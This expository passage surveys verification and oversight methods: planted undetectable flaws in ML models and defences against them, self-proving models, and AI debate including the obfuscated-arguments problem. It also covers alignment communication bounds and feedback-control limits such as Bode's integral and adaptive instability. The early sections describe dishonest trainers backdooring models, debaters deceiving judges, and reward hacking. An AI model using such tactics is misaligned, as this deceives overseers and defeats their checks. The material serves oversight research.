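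Training a large neural network usually provides no proof that the result is close to the best in its class, so even an honest company might be unable to prove this about its model. Mutreja and Shafer propose a weaker standard that only requires the model to be about as good as what a named training algorithm would produce on average.

### Flaws on rare inputs

All these guarantees concern average loss, so a model that passes with ε = 1% might still fail on 1% of inputs, and its trainer could have chosen which ones. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can build a model with a flaw that no efficient test can find.

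Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, reply that it is sometimes possible to remove such flaws without detecting them. Their techniques build on an idea called random self-reducibility, which a simple case can illustrate. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is always some fixed multiple of x, in arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, and the model is right on 99% of inputs. To find f(x), the user picks a random number r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts:

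f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x)

Each question, taken alone, is completely random, so for any x the model gets at least one of them wrong with probability at most 2%. If the user repeats this nine times and takes the majority answer, the probability of an error falls below one in a million. A flaw planted at a particular x is useless to the trainer, because the user almost never asks about x directly.

Ordinary tests can establish that the model is right on 99% of random inputs, and the random shift turns this average into a guarantee for every input. The user doesn't need access to the model's weights. The trainer can't disable the defence, because it relies on a property of the correct answers, which the trainer doesn't control. The defence only works for problems whose correct answers have this property, and medical diagnosis isn't known to be one of them, since no known formula connects the diagnosis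 for one X-ray to the diagnoses for two random ones.

### Models that prove each answer

A prover could prove every answer a model gives, instead of proving once that the model is good. In 2024, Noga Amit and colleagues proposed self-proving models, which are trained to convince a verifier that their answers are correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes them as using a fixed, hand-specified verifier, which questions the trained model about each answer.

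Suppose, for example, that a model outputs 12 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36. The verifier can easily confirm that 12 divides both numbers, but not that it is the largest number that does. If the model also outputs the equation 84 − 2 × 36 = 12, the verifier can easily confirm both, because any number that divides 84 and 36 must also divide 84 − 2 × 36.

This check rejects every wrong answer, however the model was trained. Training affects only how often the model proves a correct answer. As with proof-carrying code, the user doesn't have to trust the supplier.

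However, writing the verifier requires a precise definition of a correct answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) instead trains the verifier along with the provers, and tests this on a toy problem about graphs and on checking code. Soundness then depends on what the verifier has learned, and a verifier that rejects false claims from the provers it was trained with may still accept a new kind of false claim.

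### Debate

For many questions about AI systems, such as whether a large piece of software is safe to use, nobody can write a verifier or judge the answer directly. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems debate the answer in front of a human judge. One debater splits its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one it considers false, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for the judge to decide. If each round halves the argument, 20 rounds reduce a million steps to one.

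*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a code review. One AI writes a long change to a program, and another claims that a function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to which version of a library is installed, and a person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing time can use a debate to reach correct answers on problems far too hard for it to solve alone. They assumed that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument.

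Real debaters can't always do this. Suppose x is the product of two large primes. Fast tests show that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that x is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. Beth Barnes described this problem, called the obfuscated arguments problem, in 2020. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it arose without prompting in earlier experiments with debate.

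Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2023, avoids the problem by not using recursion. The debaters must write out the complete argument in steps that a human could judge. If the honest debater can do this, it can always win with a feasible amount of computation. In the code review, however, the author would have to document every part of the program in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This loses the main advantage of the original proposal, in which the debaters only had to work out the part of the argument they disagreed about.

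Prover-estimator debate uses recursion again but changes the opponent's task. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator only states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The prover has to get the direction of the error right, and its reward depends on how wrong the estimator was.

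If x is the product of two primes, the prover might divide the possible factors up to √x into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. The estimator can't tell which one, but it can state that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and give each a 90% probability of being true. The range the prover picks probably contains no factor, so the estimator's 90% was off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover repeats this in the next round, the error is at most 1 point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

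Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover, there is an estimator that uses a bounded multiple of the prover's computation and keeps the average reward for wrong answers close to zero. An honest prover can win only if it knows the answer to every subclaim that could come up and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do is 4-stable. An honest prover will lose with a correct argument that depends delicately on many uncertain steps, because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones.

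Under these assumptions, if training reaches a suitable equilibrium, the prover answers correctly on all but a small fraction of questions. The theorem doesn't show that training will reach one, and a prover that is right on average could still win with wrong answers to a few rare questions. To keep the fraction of wrong answers fixed, the proof allows the estimator's computation to grow in proportion to ρ^(2(d+1)), where d is now the number of rounds. With ρ = 4 and ten rounds, this factor is about 2 × 10¹³. This is an upper bound, and a trained estimator may need much less.

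An earlier version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false. Three of the authors found and fixed the error. The theorem assumes that the human judges the final small claim correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* drops this assumption and studies reviewers who make mistakes. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, experiments in which language models play both the debaters and the judge have shown some gains in the judge's accuracy. These results apply to particular models and questions and are not evidence about the theorem's assumptions.

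### Agreement among many people and objectives

Checking can be expensive even if nobody lies. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation in which N agents, some human and some AI, have to reach approximate agreement on M objectives. Their estimates may differ by at most ε, and they must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that for some tasks the agents have to exchange on the order of

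M N² log(1/ε)

bits, however rational they are and however much computing power they have.

For ten agents, a thousand objectives and ε = 1%, this bound is about 80 kilobytes if we ignore the constant factor. For eight billion people and a single objective, it is about 7 gigabytes per person. So the result is a serious obstacle to aligning an AI system with everyone individually, but not to aligning it with a small group. A society could reduce N by appointing representatives, but the representatives might agree on something that the people they represent would reject.

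*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) adds that when the number of possible situations is large and overseers see only a limited sample, reward hacking is inevitable somewhere, meaning that the system earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend. A sample tends to miss rare situations with serious consequences. Nayebi concludes that overseers should concentrate on the situations that matter most for safety instead of covering all situations evenly. This requires knowing in advance which situations matter most.

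## Feedback control of an unstable system

The methods described so far check a system before anyone relies on it, or check its answers one at a time. Feedback corrects a system while it runs, so its designer doesn't have to foresee every disturbance. But each correction arrives a little late, which can make a disturbance worse. The engineer Hendrik Bode described the resulting waterbed effect in the 1940s. A later version of his integral, for unstable systems, shows how fragile even the best controller must be.

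### How feedback changes a disturbance

Bode's result concerns linear systems, whose response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. If the input to a stable linear system is a sine wave, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different size and timing. For each frequency, engineers record both changes in one complex number. Its magnitude gives the change in size, and its angle gives the shift in timing. Let P be this number for the system and C the number for its controller.

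Suppose a disturbance d adds to the measured output y. Without feedback, y would equal d. With feedback, the controller reacts to y, and its reaction passes through the system and returns as −PCy. So y = d − PCy, which gives

y = S d, where S = 1/(1 + PC)

S is called the sensitivity function. If |S| is 0.1 at some frequency, feedback cuts disturbances at that frequency to a tenth. If |S| is 2, feedback doubles them, because the correction arrives so late that it pushes in the same direction as the disturbance.

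The sensitivity function also measures how fragile the loop is. If PC equals −1 at some frequency, an oscillation at that frequency sustains itself without any disturbance, and the loop is on the edge of instability. The distance between PC and −1 is |1 + PC|, or 1/|S|. So where |S| is 10, changing PC by 0.1 in the wrong direction brings the loop to that edge.

### Bode's integral

An unstable pole p is a rate of growth: left alone, the system has a motion that grows like e^(pt). If the loop has unstable poles p₁, p₂ and so on (or their real parts, if they are complex), every linear controller that stabilises it satisfies

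∫ ln|S| dω = π(p₁ + p₂ + …)

where ω is the frequency in radians per second and the integral runs from zero to infinity. If the loop has no unstable poles, the right-hand side is zero. Schuster (2025), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, states the condition exactly: PC must have at least two more poles than zeros, so at high frequencies it shrinks at least as fast as 1/ω².

The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. In a stable loop, the negative and positive areas are equal. For example, halving disturbances over a range of 10 rad/s produces a negative area of 6.9, so the controller has to double them over another 10 rad/s or amplify them by 7% over 100 rad/s. In an unstable loop, the positive area must exceed the negative area by π times the sum of the poles.

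In *Respect the Unstable*, first given as a lecture in 1989, Stein (2003) calls this a conservation law and names the conserved quantity "dirt". A control designer, like a ditch digger, can move the dirt but never get rid of it.

The term πp comes from extending S to complex frequencies s. P is infinite at s = p, so S is zero there. Dividing S by (s − p)/(s + p) removes this zero without changing |S| at ordinary frequencies, where s = iω and the fraction has magnitude 1. The logarithm of the quotient then has no singularities in the right half of the complex plane, so its integral around the edge of that half-plane is zero by Cauchy's theorem. Apart from a factor of i, the ordinary frequencies contribute 2∫ ln|S| dω to this integral and the arc at infinity contributes −2πp, so ∫ ln|S| dω must equal πp.

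The condition on high frequencies is essential. Take a single number x that changes at the rate px + u, and a controller that applies u = −4px. Then

|S|² = (ω² + p²)/(ω² + 9p²)

which is below 1 at every frequency, so this controller amplifies nothing. But it would have to respond instantly to arbitrarily fast wobbles. Any real sensor or motor lags behind, and once the loop includes that lag, the integral is πp again.

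One might hope to spread the amplification so thinly over high frequencies that it does no harm. Stein objects that PC would then have to follow a precise path around −1 over a very wide range, and no hardware is that predictable. Above some frequency Ω, which he calls the available bandwidth, parts bend, computers sample too slowly and models stop being accurate. The designer can only make sure that PC is small there, which leaves |S| close to 1. Nearly all the amplification therefore has to fit below Ω. Spreading it evenly gives the lowest possible peak:

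|S| = exp(πp/Ω)

### Why short sticks are hard to balance

For a stick of length L with its mass at the top, p = √(g/L), so a shorter stick falls faster. Stein estimates that perception, thought and muscle limit a person's available bandwidth to about 2 Hz, or 12.6 rad/s. With this bandwidth, the formula becomes exp(p/4).

The delay between seeing and moving gives a separate estimate. Let T = PC/(1 + PC), which measures how strongly sensor noise moves the output. S and T always add up to 1, so T must equal 1 at s = p, where S is zero. A delay of θ seconds contributes a factor of e^(−θs) to T. This factor is e^(−pθ) at s = p, so the rest of T must equal e^(pθ) there. A stable function has its largest magnitude at ordinary frequencies, where the delay changes only the timing, so |T| must reach at least e^(pθ) at some frequency. This is the earlier formula with the delay in place of the ¼. The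 last column uses the 0.3-second delay that Leong and Doyle assume.

| Stick length | p (rad/s) | Lowest possible peak of S, from bandwidth | Lowest possible peak of T, from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 30 cm | 5.7 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| 10 cm | 9.9 | 12 | 20 |

With a 10 cm stick, PC comes within about 0.08 of −1 even if the person balances it as well as possible, so an error of about 8% at the frequency where PC is closest to −1 makes the stick fall. The exact figures depend on the assumed bandwidth. For Stein's range of 10 to 15 rad/s, the minimum peak sensitivity, which is the reciprocal of this distance, is between 8 and 22 for the 10 cm stick, but only between 1.9 and 2.7 for the 1 m stick.

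The point that the controller watches adds another limit. A push to the right first moves a point partway up the stick to the right, and then to the left as the stick topples, so the first reading is misleading. Mathematically, P has an unstable zero z, a complex frequency in the right half-plane at which the system's output vanishes. The peaks of S and T are then both at least

(z + p)/|z − p|

For the cart and pole that Xu and colleagues simulated, the bound is 2.0 if the visible point is 0.9 m up the 1 m pole, 2.8 at 0.8 m and 3.7 at 0.7 m. If the controller sees only the cart, the bound is 42. Schuster gives the same figure for a hand ten times as heavy as the rod. In principle such a controller can balance the pole, but the slightest error would upset it.

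### The X-29

The X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings, flew from 1984 to 1992. A stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down to keep it level, which works against the lift from the wings. The designers of the X-29 avoided this by making it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds. But lift acts further forward at lower speeds, so the aircraft was far more unstable when flying slower, with a pole of up to 6 rad/s. By Stein's comparison, flying it by hand would be like balancing a stick about 30 cm long.

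Stein estimated the control loop's available bandwidth from the limits of its parts. The sensors were good to 120 rad/s, the airflow was predictable to about 100, and the actuators that moved the control surfaces worked to about 70. The computers passed signals reliably only up to 30 or 40 rad/s, and the fuselage began to bend at about 40. He therefore took Ω = 40 rad/s.

The aircraft also had to follow its pilot's commands well at frequencies up to Ω₁ = 3 rad/s, and the reduced sensitivity in that range requires more amplification elsewhere. The lowest possible peak becomes

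exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ω)

or about 1.75. A person balancing a 1 m stick does worse than this, but military aircraft have stricter requirements. One of them was a phase margin of 45°. The phase margin is the extra delay, in degrees of a cycle, that a loop can tolerate at the frequency where |PC| = 1. The best design that Stein could derive from his idealised sensitivity curve had a margin of 35°. Several teams had worked on the controller, and none had met the requirement. The aircraft flew only because officials relaxed the specification. It completed 374 test flights without incident.

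Stein overstates how conclusively a short calculation at the start would have predicted this. A phase margin of 45° means that |S| is about 1.3 at one frequency, but Bode's integral fixes only an average over all frequencies. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) analyses six detailed models of the X-29. One of them, for a less unstable flight condition, has a peak sensitivity of 1.8 and a phase margin of exactly 45°, so a peak of 1.75 does not by itself rule out the required margin. The two most unstable models have phase margins of about 35°, as Stein predicted, which in one of them is enough to tolerate an extra delay of about 43 milliseconds.

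Grauer confirms the figure of 40 rad/s but disputes where it comes from. The main limit was an actuator that began to lag at about 20 rad/s, and the controller partly compensated for it. The fuselage began to bend only at about 70 rad/s, and the computers were fast enough. In one model, the actuators and the basic controller allowed a bandwidth of about 25 rad/s. Adding the sensor and filters reduced this to 16 rad/s, and a compensating filter in the controller raised it to 40 rad/s. The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller, so a lower limit based on it does not hold for every design. Bode's integral had the same value in all three cases, equal to π times the pole to four decimal places.

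Grauer then applied the method to NASA's X-59, a supersonic aircraft designed to make a quieter sonic boom. It is about half as unstable as the X-29, but its structure starts to bend at about 33 rad/s. In 203 models of the aircraft, Grauer found higher peaks than Stein's formula predicted. The gain and phase margins were still acceptable when he measured them directly. He concludes that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design.

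### When the controller runs out of force

Bode's integral does not account for limits on how hard a controller can push. If x changes at the rate px + u and u can be at most U in either direction, then x keeps growing once it exceeds U/p, whatever the controller does. Similarly, if the hand balancing a stick can accelerate at no more than a tenth of g, it cannot save a stick that is at rest and tilted by more than about 5.7°. This limit does not depend on linearity, so it applies to trained neural networks as well as hand-designed rules.

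Limits on actuator speed have a similar effect. Sweden's Gripen fighter was about half as unstable as the X-29, and one crashed while landing on an early test flight in 1989. Stein reports that the cause was an unstable oscillation in which the control surfaces could not move as fast as the controller commanded. Engineers redesigned the controller, but a second Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons.

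Stein also applies this reasoning to the Chernobyl reactor, which was unstable at low power because more steam made the reaction stronger. He estimates its pole during the accident at 1.5 to 2 rad/s, about the same as that of a 3 m stick, which falls slowly enough to balance easily. The pole alone would have made the reactor look easy to control, but the control rods were already moving at full speed and could not stop the rise in power.

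An unstable system also has no harmless default input for a filter to fall back on. A balanced stick falls if the controller does nothing, so switching off a suspicious controller is safe only if another one takes over. The X-29 had three digital control channels that voted on each command, and three analogue backups that used much simpler rules.

### Optimal but fragile

A controller that is optimal for its model can be far more fragile than Bode's integral requires. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) measures every variable in the system's state and minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared inputs. Recht (2026) explains in *Structured Uncertainties* that LQR is also robust, because the loop stays stable if the input has at least half its assumed effect, with no upper limit.

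Most controllers can't measure the full state of the system. A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator therefore uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from noisy measurements and a model of the system, then applies the LQR rule to the estimate. Although each part is optimal for its task, *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that the combination has no guaranteed margins.

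The proof is an example with two variables:

- x₁ changes at the rate x₁ + x₂ + w
- x₂ changes at the rate x₂ + u + w
- the controller measures x₁ plus noise

Here w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, and the measurement noise has intensity 1. The controller minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal input is −f times the sum of the estimates of x₁ and x₂, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects each estimate by d times the difference between the measured and predicted values of x₁, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

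Now suppose the input actually has m times the effect that the model assumes. Doyle shows that the loop can be stable only if

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

Both d and f are at least 4, so df is at least 16. An input 6.25% stronger than assumed therefore makes the system unstable, whatever q and σ the designer chooses. If q and σ are both 100, an excess of 0.7% is enough, and if both are 1,000, less than 0.1% is enough. Engineers had often raised q and σ because they believed this made a controller more robust.

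The fragility comes from how the filter and the controller interact. The filter predicts the effects of the controller's inputs. If an input is slightly stronger than the model assumes, the filter wrongly treats the extra movement as a change in the state, and the controller responds to that apparent change. Larger values of d and f make both responses stronger.

A standard PID controller, which acts on the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, can stabilise the system with any input effect from about a third of the assumed value upwards, so the system itself is not especially hard to control. Doyle's result therefore limits one design method, whereas Bode's integral applies to every linear controller that stabilises the system. Doyle's result shows that a controller that is optimal for a model is not necessarily robust to errors in it, so designers have to check the margins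 separately.

Doyle suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise. In this example, designing it for a very large disturbance that enters only where the input does restores nearly all the robustness of LQR to the LQG regulator, but makes the filter more sensitive to measurement noise.

In robust control, engineers design a controller for a set of possible systems instead of a single model. H∞ control, for example, minimises the largest amplification at any frequency, whereas LQG minimises an average. Doyle also developed the structured singular value, which measures how large a modelling error can get before the loop becomes unstable, given what kinds of error are plausible. In an example from Recht, several coupled loops tolerate errors in strength of up to 2 if the error is the same in all of them, but only 0.004 if errors in one loop can leak into the others. Testing each loop separately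 would miss this. Robust control can reveal and remove avoidable fragility, but it cannot reduce fragility below the limits set by Bode's integral.

### What applies to learned controllers

Bode's integral applies to a linear control rule whether it comes from reinforcement learning or a textbook. A smooth neural network responds almost linearly to small wobbles around the upright position, so the integral also applies to its behaviour near that position, as long as the network stabilises the stick there.

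For large movements, the sensitivity function is no longer defined, because a nonlinear controller can turn a wobble at one frequency into motion at others. But Xu and colleagues note that similar lower bounds on worst-case amplification hold for nonlinear and time-varying controllers, provided that the system itself is linear. In their experiments, position errors from a colour camera were about eight times as large as those from a depth camera, and these errors did more harm when more of the pole was hidden. The theory predicts this, because hiding the top of the pole raises the minimum peak of T, and T multiplies sensor noise.

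Nonlinear control can help when the system is uncertain. *React to Surprises* (2025) trains neural controllers with a structure that guarantees stability regardless of how training goes. In one task, the controller had to balance a linear model of a cart and pole without being given the pole's mass. It performed almost as well as a fixed LQG controller designed for the true mass. An LQG controller designed for a typical mass and a linear version of the learned controller both did worse, which suggests that the network had learned to adapt to the mass it encountered. It did not beat the best controller designed with full knowledge of the system, so its advantage came from handling uncertainty rather than from exceeding the limits on a known system.

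Learned perception makes Doyle's warning relevant again, because the controller works from an estimate of the state. *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (2026) proves that a controller designed for a learned encoding of the state also stabilises the real system if the encoding's error is small enough. The allowable error shrinks as the controller reacts more strongly, which resembles the effect of large d and f in Doyle's example.

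Engineers can also change the system. Schuster's options are to alter the apparatus, move or add sensors and actuators, or add equipment that dampens disturbances. A controller that measures only the cart's position faces the bound of 42, but adding a sensor for the pole's angle removes the misleading reading that causes this bound. Slowing the pole's fall requires a longer pole, because sensors don't affect how fast it falls. Schuster also shows that a controller given a planned movement in advance can follow it perfectly by acting early, despite a delay or an unstable zero. A camera that detects an approaching obstacle offers a similar advantage, but only against disturbances it can detect in time.

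Many learning systems have no useful description in terms of frequencies. A language model's reply to a prompt is not a steady oscillation with an amplitude and a delay, so there is no P to put into Bode's integral, and the integral can't measure how hard the model is to steer. The argument about limited force applies more easily to these systems because it requires only a model of how the system's state changes. If the state can reach a region from which every permitted input leads further away, no controller can bring it back from there. Applying this argument to a particular system still requires showing that such a region exists.

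## Controlling a system whose behaviour must be learned

Bode's integral limits even a controller with an exact model of its system. Many controllers must also learn how their system responds while steering it. An adaptive controller does this by using measurements to adjust its parameters, as in the solution to the crossed-wires problem. But wrong estimates lead to wrong inputs, so the system can move away from its target faster than the controller learns.

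### Adaptive controllers that became unstable

By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that their adaptive controllers would stabilise any linear system of a given type. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed that small departures from that type could make these controllers unstable.

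In the main example, the designer believes that the output y changes at the rate −y + 2u, where u is the input. The real system also passes u through an extra stage, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which responds about 15 times as fast as the rest and has almost no effect on slow movements. Engineers call behaviour that the model omits "unmodelled dynamics".

The controller applies u = k₁y + k₂r, where r is the command it should follow. It computes the difference e between y and the output of a reference model, which responds to r as the designer wants. The parameters k₁ and k₂ each change at a rate proportional to e times the signal that the parameter multiplies. For the designer's model of the controlled system, the ideal values are k₁ = −1 and k₂ = 1.5. Rohrs and colleagues started the simulation fairly close to these values, at k₁ = −0.65 and k₂ = 1.14.

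They then held the command constant and added a small oscillation to the measured output. The oscillation appears in both the measured y and e, so their product contains its square, which never averages to zero, and k₁ drifts steadily downwards. In the designer's model this would be harmless, because a more negative k₁ only makes the correction stronger. In the real system, the extra stage delays the correction, and the loop becomes unstable once k₁ falls below about −17. In the simulation, the output seemed to have settled while k₁ was still drifting towards instability.

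Reducing the disturbance only delays instability. The time until instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time. A constant disturbance also caused instability.

A second mechanism can make the loop unstable without a disturbance. At 16.1 rad/s, the real loop lags by half a cycle, so a correction at that frequency has the wrong sign. When the command oscillated at this frequency, adaptation amplified the oscillation until the loop became unstable. A command that oscillated at 8 rad/s did not cause this instability.

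The stability proofs were correct, but they assumed the designer knew the system's relative degree, its number of poles minus its number of zeros. The extra stage raises the relative degree from 1 to 3. Since every physical system has some unmodelled fast dynamics, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that nobody could use the existing algorithms with confidence in practice. In the journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) limited this conclusion to the algorithms as published and recommended using those only with safeguards, such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

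They also discussed a possible repair, varying the command enough for the data to keep correcting the parameters. The variation has to be mostly slow, because fast variation triggers the second mechanism. Even then, the controller may tolerate only very small disturbances. In a commentary printed with the journal version, the control theorist Karl Åström advised "don't fit a model to bad data" and suggested monitoring the signals and switching adaptation off when they contain too little information.

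Another repair is to keep the parameters within fixed limits. If k₁ had to stay between −10 and 0, for example, it could not drift to −17. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a smooth version of this idea and prove that it withstands unmodelled dynamics in linear systems whose full state the controller can measure. A timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) describes adaptive control as widely used in industry after such modifications. But the designer must know something about the dynamics left out of the model, since a safe limit on k₁ depends on how fast the extra stage is.

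### How much uncertainty feedback can overcome

Those failures concerned particular algorithms. In 2000, Xie and Guo determined what any feedback law could achieve for the system

y_{t+1} = f(y_t) + u_t + w_{t+1}

Here y is the measured state, u is the input and w is a disturbance of limited but unknown size. The controller knows nothing about the function f except a bound L on how steep it can be. Precisely, for every number ℓ greater than L there must be a constant c such that

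|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ℓ|x − x′| + c for all x and x′

The constant allows f to have jumps of limited size. The theorem, as stated by Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, has two halves:

- If L < 3/2 + √2, or about 2.914, there is a feedback law that keeps y and u bounded for every such f, from every starting point.
- If L ≥ 3/2 + √2, then for every feedback law and every starting point there is such an f for which y is unbounded.

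A feedback law can be almost any function of all past measurements, so the second half covers neural networks of any size. As in the crossed-wires example, every feedback law fails for some f, but a controller that knew f could apply u = −f(y), however large L was.

To see where the number comes from, suppose that y_t is a distance d from the nearest state the controller has already visited. The controller can assume that f has the same value at both, and this guess is wrong by at most Ld if we ignore the disturbance and the constant c. Its best aim is the centre of the range of states visited so far. If that range has width W, the next state can land outside it by up to Ld − W/2. When each new state lands as far outside as possible, the widths follow the rule

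W_{t+1} = (L + ½)W_t − L W_{t−1}

The range can keep growing by a factor of z at each step only if z satisfies z² − (L + ½)z + L = 0. This equation has a real solution only if (L + ½)² ≥ 4L, which for L above 1 means L ≥ 3/2 + √2.

Suppose L = 2, the first range has width 1, and the next state lands 10 outside it. The following states can land outside the growing range by 14.5, 16.25 and 11.6, but the one after that must land inside. The range is now about 53 wide and its largest gap is 16.25, so no later state can leave it. If L = 3, the distances are 10, 24.5, 56 and 122, and each later one is at least double the one before. The controller learns something from every step, but each new state is too far from the earlier ones for them to help much.

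Knowing the shape of f helps a great deal. Guo considers a response θf(y), where f is known and grows like y^b, θ is an unknown number, and the disturbance is Gaussian noise. If b < 4, a controller that estimates θ by least squares and cancels the estimated response keeps the system stable. If b ≥ 4, every feedback law has some chance of failing, in which case y grows faster than exponentially. Without noise, a single observation would reveal θ, so b wouldn't matter.

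A similar rough calculation explains the 4. When y grows quickly, the latest observation used to estimate θ is the most informative, and noise leaves an error of about 1/(y_{t−1})^b in the estimate. The response multiplies this error by (y_t)^b, so

y_{t+1} ≈ (y_t / y_{t−1})^b

The logarithm of y can keep growing by a factor of z at each step only if z² − bz + b = 0, which has a real solution only if b ≥ 4. At b = 4 the solution is z = 2, so y is roughly squared at every step. The estimate of θ keeps improving, but too slowly to stop this growth. The limit is stricter when several parameters are unknown. Guo reports that if any term grows faster than y, feedback generally fails once there are enough unknown parameters.

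The controller also has to measure often enough. Suppose x changes continuously at the rate f(x) + u, where |f(x)| ≤ L|x| + c, and the controller can set a new input only every h seconds. Guo reports that one controller can stabilise every such system if Lh is below ln 4, or about 1.39, but that no controller can if Lh is above 7.53. The survey leaves the cases in between open. If L is 10 per second, measuring every 0.13 seconds is often enough, but measuring every 0.76 seconds is not.

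Some systems change while the controller is learning about them. Take x_{t+1} = Ax_t + u_t plus noise, where A switches between two values with probability p at each step and the controller can't see which value applies. According to Guo, feedback can stabilise this system exactly when

(A₂ − A₁)² p(1 − p) < 1

If the two values differ by 3, p has to be below about 13% or above about 87%. A system that switches at almost every step is as manageable as one that rarely switches, because both are predictable.

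### Thresholds for larger systems

The Xie-Guo threshold falls when unknown systems influence each other. In *Feedback Capacity over Networks*, Li and Shi (2017) prove that when all the systems in a network have the same unknown response, the threshold is 2.914 divided by the largest total influence on any one system. If a system has three neighbours that each influence it with weight 1, the threshold is 0.97, even if a central controller observes and steers the entire network.

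In the August 2026 preprint *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, Liu (2026) extends the theorem to states with d components, coupled by an unknown function, and an input for each component. Liu treats the problem as a game in which an adversary chooses the system's responses as the game proceeds. For every d, there is a threshold below which one feedback law works for all the systems, and at or above which none does.

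| Components | Threshold for L |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.914 |
| 2 | Between 1.4 and 2.914 |
| 100 | Between 1 and 1.141 |
| 1,000 | Between 1 and 1.020 |

For large d, the threshold is approximately 1 + (ln d)/(2d). A system with L below 1 stays bounded without control, so with 1,000 components feedback raises the largest manageable L by at most 2%. This is plausibly because a space with so many dimensions has room for each new state to be far from all the earlier ones.

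### When stabilisation needs exponentially many observations

All these thresholds concern unknown nonlinear functions. For an unknown linear system, enough data can usually reveal a stabilising rule, but "enough" may be far more than anyone can collect. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, prove that the number of observations can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Their example is a chain of n variables in which the input enters at the far end:

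- x₁ becomes x₁ ± μx₂ plus noise
- each variable from x₂ to x_{n−1} becomes μ times the next one along
- x_n becomes μu

Because μ is less than 1, the input's effect shrinks at each link. It reaches x₁ after n steps, at only μⁿ times its original size. Without control, noise accumulates in x₁, which wanders arbitrarily far away. Preventing this requires knowing whether the sign in the first line is plus or minus, as in the crossed-wires problem, but here the input's effect on x₁ is very weak.

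The only evidence about the sign is an effect of size μⁿu in x₁, obscured by noise of size 1. Averaging N observations reduces the noise by a factor of √N, so detecting the effect takes on the order of 1/μ²ⁿ observations. With μ = ½, 95% confidence and inputs as strong as the noise, the theorem requires at least 250,000 observations for 10 variables and 260 billion for 20. At 50 observations a second, collecting them would take 83 minutes and 165 years, respectively. If the actuators could produce inputs ten times as strong, the required number of observations would fall a hundredfold in both cases.

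The difficulty depends on the intermediate variables having no noise of their own. If x₂ had its own noise, that noise would soon show up in x₁ and reveal the sign. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* proves more generally that a polynomial number of observations is enough to identify a system (estimate its equations) if noise or inputs act directly on every variable.

Extra inputs reduce the number of observations needed, even without noise. The controllability index is the number of steps the inputs need to influence every variable, which is n in the chain. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that the number of observations needed is at most exponential in this index, provided that the links are not arbitrarily weak. If extra inputs along the 20-variable chain reduce the index to 5, the lower bound falls from 260 billion observations to about 240, and the upper bound also falls.

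In *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) show that a system can be hard to stabilise without being hard to identify. In their chain, noise acts on every variable, and x₁ grows by a factor r greater than 1 at each step if nothing corrects it. They compare two versions of this system that differ only in the direct effect of the input on x₁, which is zero in one version and m in the other.

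Estimating this number to within, say, 1% takes no more data for a long chain than for a short one. But a fixed linear rule that stabilises the first version can stabilise the second only if m is smaller than (2v/(r − 1))ⁿ, where v is the strength of each link. With r = 3.2 and v = 0.55, this limit is 1/2ⁿ. For ten variables, two systems that differ by only 0.002 in one number therefore need different controllers. Telling them apart with 95% confidence takes about a million observations if the input and the noise are equally strong. A learner can thus have a model that is accurate by any ordinary standard and still choose a rule that makes the system unstable.

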